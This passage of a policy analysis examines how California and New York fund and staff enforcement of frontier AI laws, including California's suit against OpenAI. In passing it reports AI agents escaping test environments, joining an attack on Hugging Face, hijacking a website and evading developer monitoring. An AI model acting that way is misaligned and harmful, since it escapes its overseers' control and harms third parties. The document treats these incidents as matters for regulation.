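The objection that OpenAI was singled out has some basis. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, and Bonta has sued neither. But an enforcer with limited staff has to choose which case to bring first, and OpenAI's involved an identified victim and an attack that lasted days. On November 12, four advocacy groups filed a wider suit under the same California statute against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations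 of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

The first lawyer listed for the groups is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. His role shows that former enforcers can still use what they learned in office to enforce the law through private cases. The groups filed four days before Bonta under the same statute, which suggests that finding a legal theory was not the hardest part of either case.

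### The lawyers on the case

The complaint names eight lawyers under Bonta: senior assistant attorney general Nicklas Akers; supervising deputies Stacey Schesser and Jon Worm; and deputy attorneys general Adelina Acuña, Ian Hogg, Katherine Read, Maneesh Sharma and Jessica Wang.

At least two of them have supervised consumer work at the office before. Akers has headed its Consumer Protection Section, and Schesser has supervised its privacy unit, which enforces the state consumer privacy law behind the Sephora settlement and the investigations of streaming services. The complaint gives only job titles for the other six, so it doesn't show how many of them worked on those cases.

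This overlap is only modest evidence that consumer-protection skills carry over, because the Unfair Competition Law is a consumer statute and consumer lawyers would normally handle a claim under it. The presence of a privacy supervisor is slightly stronger evidence. Privacy investigators often compare a company's promises about data with what its systems do, and Bonta is similarly comparing OpenAI's promises about testing with its conduct.

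The complaint lists no technologist alongside the lawyers. The office may still have had technical help, since complaints normally list only attorneys and expert witnesses usually appear later. But in the introduction Bonta relies on OpenAI's admissions, Hugging Face's discovery of the attack, and incidents that OpenAI and others had identified. He describes no test that the state ran and no log that its own experts examined.

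### What OpenAI could have to pay

Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on what a judge counts as a violation. The first two rows below use figures from the case, and the last assumes a million Californians for illustration.

| What counts as one violation | Number | One defendant | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
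| Each alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading safety statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each agent would not change the penalty much, and it would be awkward because OpenAI made its decisions about the test once, not separately for each agent.

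The deception claims could produce a much larger total. In 2020, a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted roughly 275,000 violations of the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws, at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced the total to about $302 million but accepted counting individual deceptive communications as violations. Bonta would need about 121,000 violations at the full $2,500 each to reach $302 million.

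He would first have to identify the statements and show how many people they reached. A blog post about secure testing is different from a brochure that a company sends to thousands of doctors, and many ChatGPT users have probably never read OpenAI's safety policies. The judge must also consider how serious the conduct was and how much money the defendant has, so multiplying by the number of users would exaggerate the likely penalty.

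SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals the maximum for 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 therefore allows larger penalties when a developer commits a few distinct breaches, while the Unfair Competition Law allows larger ones when a company misleads many people. If OpenAI broke its framework once but made misleading claims to 100,000 customers, the maximum would be $1 million under SB 53 and $250 million per defendant under the Unfair Competition Law.

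Bonta is also asking OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and give up profits from the alleged violations. But the public may benefit most from a court order on how OpenAI tests its models. In August the company said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet restrictions and adding monitoring. A judge could make those promises binding and require OpenAI to report on them regularly, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with the lender Earnest.

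### How much of the skill carried over

Bonta's office did several things that an experienced consumer-protection office should be able to do. It found laws that fit conduct the frontier law's reporting rule didn't cover. It used subpoenas, compared OpenAI's assurances with its behavior, and sued within four months of the first public report. In a case with much simpler facts, California took about 14 months to get from checking retailers' websites to settling with Sephora. The two periods aren't equivalent, because the OpenAI case has only been filed, but the office clearly acted quickly.

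The figure of more than 80 losses of control is the best evidence that the investigation produced new information. If Bonta's account is right, his lawyers got OpenAI to admit to about three times as many incidents as it had made public. No watchdog group could have forced the company to answer. The lawyers also asked for details of the individual incidents, not just a total, much as investigators in the Earnest case had sought the records behind that company's policies.

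But Hugging Face discovered the attack, not the attorney general's office, and OpenAI says its own staff had not realized what was happening. If the agents had chosen a target that failed to notice them, the attorney general would probably have had nothing to investigate. Journalists have found incidents too. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed episode in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

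SB 53's other reporting channels may not have helped either. A confidential risk summary from OpenAI to the Office of Emergency Services might have contained an early warning, but the law restricts access to staff with a specific need. The law expressly lets the office share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no similar permission for risk summaries. Hugging Face, like any member of the public, could have reported a critical safety incident to the office, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

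Much of the early explanation also came from outside the attorney general's office. Before Bonta announced an investigation, OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own, and METR and Redwood had published their findings. An office with little technical knowledge could have built much of a complaint from that material. Using it was sensible, but it makes the case weaker evidence that consumer-protection skill carries over. METR and Redwood had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so Bonta's lawyers could concentrate on those.

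The case is better evidence that a state attorney general can start such a lawsuit than that one can win it. OpenAI can now contest what counts as a loss of control, whether its assurances misled anyone, and whether its testing is a public nuisance. The state can demand evidence through the court, which may get it the records that OpenAI allegedly withheld. To show from those records that the safeguards were inadequate, Bonta will probably need an expert who can explain how well a company should isolate a model that is good at finding flaws its developers have missed. METR had Anthropic's cooperation when it studied that company, whereas OpenAI's lawyers and engineers will challenge each step of the California expert's analysis.

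## Whether the two kinds of law compete for the same staff

Two of the lawyers on California's case against OpenAI have supervised the state's consumer and privacy cases. While they work on the OpenAI case, they have less time for cases against data brokers and misleading advertisers, so a frontier case can take staff away from ordinary ones. Critics of the frontier laws worry more that ordinary cases will take staff away from frontier ones, because ordinary cases come with complaints and victims. New York and California have divided the work differently, so they are useful to compare, although New York's law has not yet taken effect.

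### New York's reporting office

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) registers large frontier developers under the RAISE Act and receives their incident reports and quarterly risk summaries. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, supports the office. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

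The office was slow to hire. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of RAISE on March 27, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but didn't announce DIGIT's first full-time employee, RAISE deputy director Marc Gilman, until September 21, 102 days before the law takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company and teaches the subject at Fordham's law school. That is good experience for setting up a filing system, but DIGIT will also need people who can tell whether a developer's risk assessment is sound.

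Gilman has help from financial-services department staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that they were already working on RAISE and that more full-time employees would join DIGIT in the following weeks and months. The state doesn't appear to have published a total staff number. The borrowed experts are useful at the start, but they have other duties, and the department would have good reason to call them back if hackers broke into a large bank.

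The department has built specialist teams before. It has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Kaitlin Asrow, its acting superintendent, told legislators in February that the team regulating virtual currency had tripled in size under her leadership and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. She was defending the department's budget, but the team's growth is some evidence that the department can hire for an unfamiliar technology. It has more power over virtual currency companies, which need a license to operate, than over AI developers. RAISE doesn't let DIGIT turn away a developer that files an accurate disclosure statement and pays its share of the costs.

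DIGIT also has work beyond RAISE. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described it as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance." An office with that mandate could easily spend most of its time on children's social media accounts. Frontier reports would then compete with present-day harms for staff time, even though New York created the office to read those reports.

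### Who pays for DIGIT

The large frontier developers pay for DIGIT's work on RAISE. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the Department of Financial Services divide the direct and indirect costs of administering the act's obligations among these developers. The act requires the shares to be "pro rata" but doesn't specify whether that means equal shares or shares based on something like revenue.

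This charge protects frontier work because DIGIT doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for the money. The act also ties the charge to RAISE, so the state would struggle to justify spending it on other digital safety projects. California's SB 53 positions, by contrast, depend on the General Fund, which pays for most state services.

Regulated companies sometimes gain influence over an agency they pay for. The risk is smaller here than with a private auditor, because a developer can't replace DIGIT with a more lenient regulator or stop paying after a critical review. A large developer that doesn't pay is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. Developers could still lobby the legislature to keep DIGIT's budget small.

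The charge probably doesn't pay for lawsuits, because it covers the cost of "administering" the act's obligations, and a separate section lets the attorney general sue over violations. New York may therefore have secure funding to read reports but no dedicated funding for enforcement.

### What DIGIT can demand

DIGIT relies mostly on information that developers send it. RAISE doesn't give it the power to issue subpoenas or inspect laboratories, though the Department of Financial Services has investigative powers under other laws that might apply in some cases. DIGIT's daily fines apply to missing or false disclosure statements, not to misleading risk summaries.

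DIGIT can, however, make rules. The act lets it consider requiring more reporting where this would help safety and transparency, and specifically mentions information about what happened after a critical safety incident. For example, DIGIT could require every developer that reports an incident to follow up with the cause and the repairs. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power to add reporting duties. A rule takes months to write and applies to every developer, so rulemaking is a poor way to get one company's test logs quickly.

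New York may be able to draw on its universities for technical advice. On November 10, Hochul launched a research center based at Binghamton University that will bring together more than 80 scientists to test advanced AI systems, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). They will use Empire AI, the state's $500 million public-private computing project. The scientists come from institutions across the state and presumably have their own teaching and research, so they probably won't test systems full time.

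The center could test publicly available models, but RAISE doesn't give it access to unreleased ones. It may not be able to see the confidential reports either. DIGIT is allowed to send those to "other governmental entities," and a center whose interim directors work at Cornell Tech and Columbia, both private institutions, might not count as one. The state could avoid this problem by hiring a few of the scientists directly.

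### The attorney general's unit

Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on November 17, six weeks before RAISE takes effect. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes reported that hiring was under way, but James hasn't published a headcount or a budget.

Besides leading enforcement of RAISE, ASSET will help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images shared without consent, according to Fox-Sowell. It will also work on privacy, cybersecurity and online scams, develop policy proposals, and provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the attorney general's office.

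Technical staff are probably the most at risk of being overbooked. Many lawyers in the office could learn to draft a subpoena for an AI company, but only a few people will be able to read the logs the company sends back. If ASSET hired three technologists and lent two to a large fraud case, the lawyers working on RAISE would have one left, even if no lawyers were reassigned.

The arrangement helps staff pass on skills. A technologist who has studied how a chatbot's suicide safeguards failed will know what its developer records about safety tests, and may need similar records when that developer departs from its frontier framework. Phillips can assign the same person to both cases without asking another agency, but when both need that person at once, she will have to decide which case waits.

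ASSET has one source of frontier cases that doesn't depend on consumer complaints. Spangler reported that James's office in September publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Their tips should give the unit some reason to keep working on frontier cases, though one person would have to sort them from everything else that arrives.

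### California's arrangement

California also assigns reports and lawsuits to different agencies, but the governor requested only two positions for the Office of Emergency Services to handle the reports, compared with eight for the Department of Justice to enforce SB 53.

Two employees can read all the risk summaries the office receives. If ten large developers each send four a year, that is 40 summaries. Two employees working 1,800 hours a year each would have 90 hours for each summary if they did nothing else, which is enough to read it carefully but not to investigate independently. If each investigation took 1,100 hours, as METR's study of Anthropic did, they could finish about three a year.

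The office can't set the work aside completely, because its annual incident report to the legislature has no end date, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The yearly deadline reserves some staff time, but mainly for counting and describing incidents that developers have already reported, and it doesn't require anyone to look for unreported ones.

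| | California emergency office | California attorney general | New York DIGIT | New York ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for frontier work | $618,000 requested | $2.2 million requested | Charge on large developers; total not published | Not published |
| Source | General Fund | General Fund | Developers | Not published |
| Staff for frontier work | 2 positions | 8 positions | First full-time hire in September 2026; total not published | Hiring in November 2026; total not published |
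| Technical help | Not specified | Outside consultants, $250,000 | Borrowed cybersecurity and AI staff | Technical staff to be shared across the office |
| Power to demand more information | None in SB 53 | Investigative subpoena | New reporting rules; no subpoena power in RAISE | Investigative subpoena |
| Access to incident reports | Receives them | If the emergency office shares them | Receives them | If DIGIT shares them |
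| Access to risk summaries | Receives them | No express permission to share them | Receives them | If DIGIT shares them |

Access to the risk summaries may matter more than the difference in staff. New York's act requires DIGIT to consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't expressly let California's office share them, so the lawyers who could issue a subpoena might never see a worrying summary.

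But DIGIT is only required to consider sharing summaries, and someone there has to recognize which ones are worrying. It would help if DIGIT and ASSET agreed in advance on what DIGIT will always forward, such as any summary in which a developer reports losing control of a model.

### Sharing reports with other states

A small staff could also do more with reports that another state has already collected. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, proposes sharing such reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. Narayan is concerned about the models that companies run internally, which can be more advanced than their public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards. Most states have no frontier AI law and no right to receive reports about those models.

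RAISE offers a plausible legal basis for sharing reports. DIGIT may send them to "other governmental entities" after considering factors such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate, and the act doesn't limit that phrase to New York agencies. DIGIT's connection with a financial regulator could also make sharing easier in practice, since state financial regulators already exchange confidential records about companies they supervise together.

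Confidentiality would be harder to guarantee. RAISE exempts the reports from New York's public-records law, even after DIGIT sends them to another agency, but New York can't change the records law of Texas or Florida. A journalist or a rival developer could request the reports there. The receiving state might exempt trade secrets or security information, but DIGIT would need to check before sending anything.

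Every additional recipient is also another place from which a report could leak. If, for illustration, each state had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3 percent with three states and about 39 percent with 50. Some of these reports may describe how a model got around its developer's monitoring, which attackers would like to know.

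If New York shares developers' quarterly summaries with other states, developers could respond by telling DIGIT less. A company that expects fifty agencies to read its summary will probably have its lawyers remove anything they can, and New York would then learn less than if it hadn't shared the summary.

A financial platform might also miss the attorney general, who would bring any case, because only the state's banking department might have an account on it. An attorney general who did receive a report but had no frontier law to enforce could still use it to decide which documents to demand in a consumer-protection investigation. The reports would save the most time in California and Illinois, which can enforce their own frontier laws.

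DIGIT could start by sharing only incident reports with those two states under a written confidentiality agreement. If that worked, other states could join as they adopted suitable protections. DIGIT should probably share the risk summaries last, because they cover unreleased models and developers have the strongest reasons to make them vague.

### Defending the laws in court

Attorneys general also need staff to defend AI laws when companies try to overturn them. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court to block a state law that requires companies to disclose what data they used to train their generative AI systems. The law was due to take effect days later. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were valuable because they were not public, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney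 General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

A few weeks later, Bonta opened his investigation of xAI over Grok, so his office was facing the same company in two disputes. A ruling for xAI in the training-data case could also affect frontier enforcement by encouraging challenges to SB 53 and RAISE, which also require developers to publish information about their models. Those laws would be less obvious targets, though, because both let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

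Colorado's Department of Law has had even more work from a single act. It has had to defend the state's automated-decision law in court, write rules for it and prepare to enforce it. The state held off enforcing the original act while xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it, and the legislature replaced the act before it took effect.

Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Even if xAI's pending lawsuit doesn't delay it, the department normally couldn't bring its first action until early March because of the 60-day cure period. The extra time helps an office that is still writing rules, but it also means Colorado's lawyers have had no practice enforcing a law the state first passed in 2024.

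Most of the lawyers who defend these laws are probably not the ones who enforce them, because large attorneys general's offices usually separate the two jobs. In California, a government law section normally handles constitutional challenges to state statutes, while the consumer lawyers on the OpenAI case belong to another division. New York's Division of State Counsel defends the state, and Phillips came to ASSET from the Economic Justice Division. An office can make exceptions, which would show in the names on its court filings. Smaller offices are less able to separate the jobs.

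Even when separate lawyers handle defense and enforcement, they draw on some of the same resources. The defense team may need a technologist to explain what a dataset summary would reveal to a competitor, and the enforcement lawyers to explain how they intend to apply the law. If the state loses a constitutional case, a federal court can also order it to pay the challenger's legal fees.

Court deadlines favor defense work in any competition for these resources. A state normally has 21 days to respond to a federal complaint, and a request to block a law immediately can require a response sooner. No judge sets a deadline for opening an investigation into a skipped safety test, so a manager who needs a technologist quickly will find it easiest to take one from that work.

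A lawsuit could also leave New York with less money to enforce RAISE but many of the same duties. The law provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. If a developer got the charge struck down, companies would still have to file their reports, and DIGIT would need another source of money to pay people to read them.

### Protecting staff time without separating the skills

New York protects routine frontier oversight better than California does. DIGIT's reviewers won't normally handle a parent's complaint about a chatbot, and New York must use its charge on developers to fund RAISE. California's two reporting positions are also separate from consumer work, but they depend on the general budget and carry fewer powers.

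Investigations have weaker protection in both states. California's eight SB 53 positions are a firmer commitment than anything James has announced for ASSET, but the Department of Justice can still move the people in them to other cases. Filling the positions quickly would help, because the state has already cut vacant positions to save money.

The department could show whether it was keeping its staff on frontier work by publishing the hours it spends on SB 53. It has counted its hours on federal matters, so it should be able to count these too. ASSET could publish the same figure for RAISE. Low hours wouldn't prove neglect in a year with few incidents, but if hours fell while unread whistleblower tips piled up, neglect would be the most likely explanation.

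Separating the staffs completely would also have a drawback, because lawyers who worked only on frontier laws might go a year or more without filing a case, while their colleagues questioned AI companies under oath every month. California's case against OpenAI has already benefited from the experience of the state's consumer and privacy supervisors.

ASSET could get most of both benefits by permanently assigning two lawyers and a technologist to RAISE and letting them join chatbot cases when frontier work is slow. Phillips would need to be able to call them back, which is easier if they don't lead the chatbot cases. The frontier laws cover so few companies that three people could know each large developer's framework well, but they would need help from the lawyers who usually work on chatbots to run a contested lawsuit.
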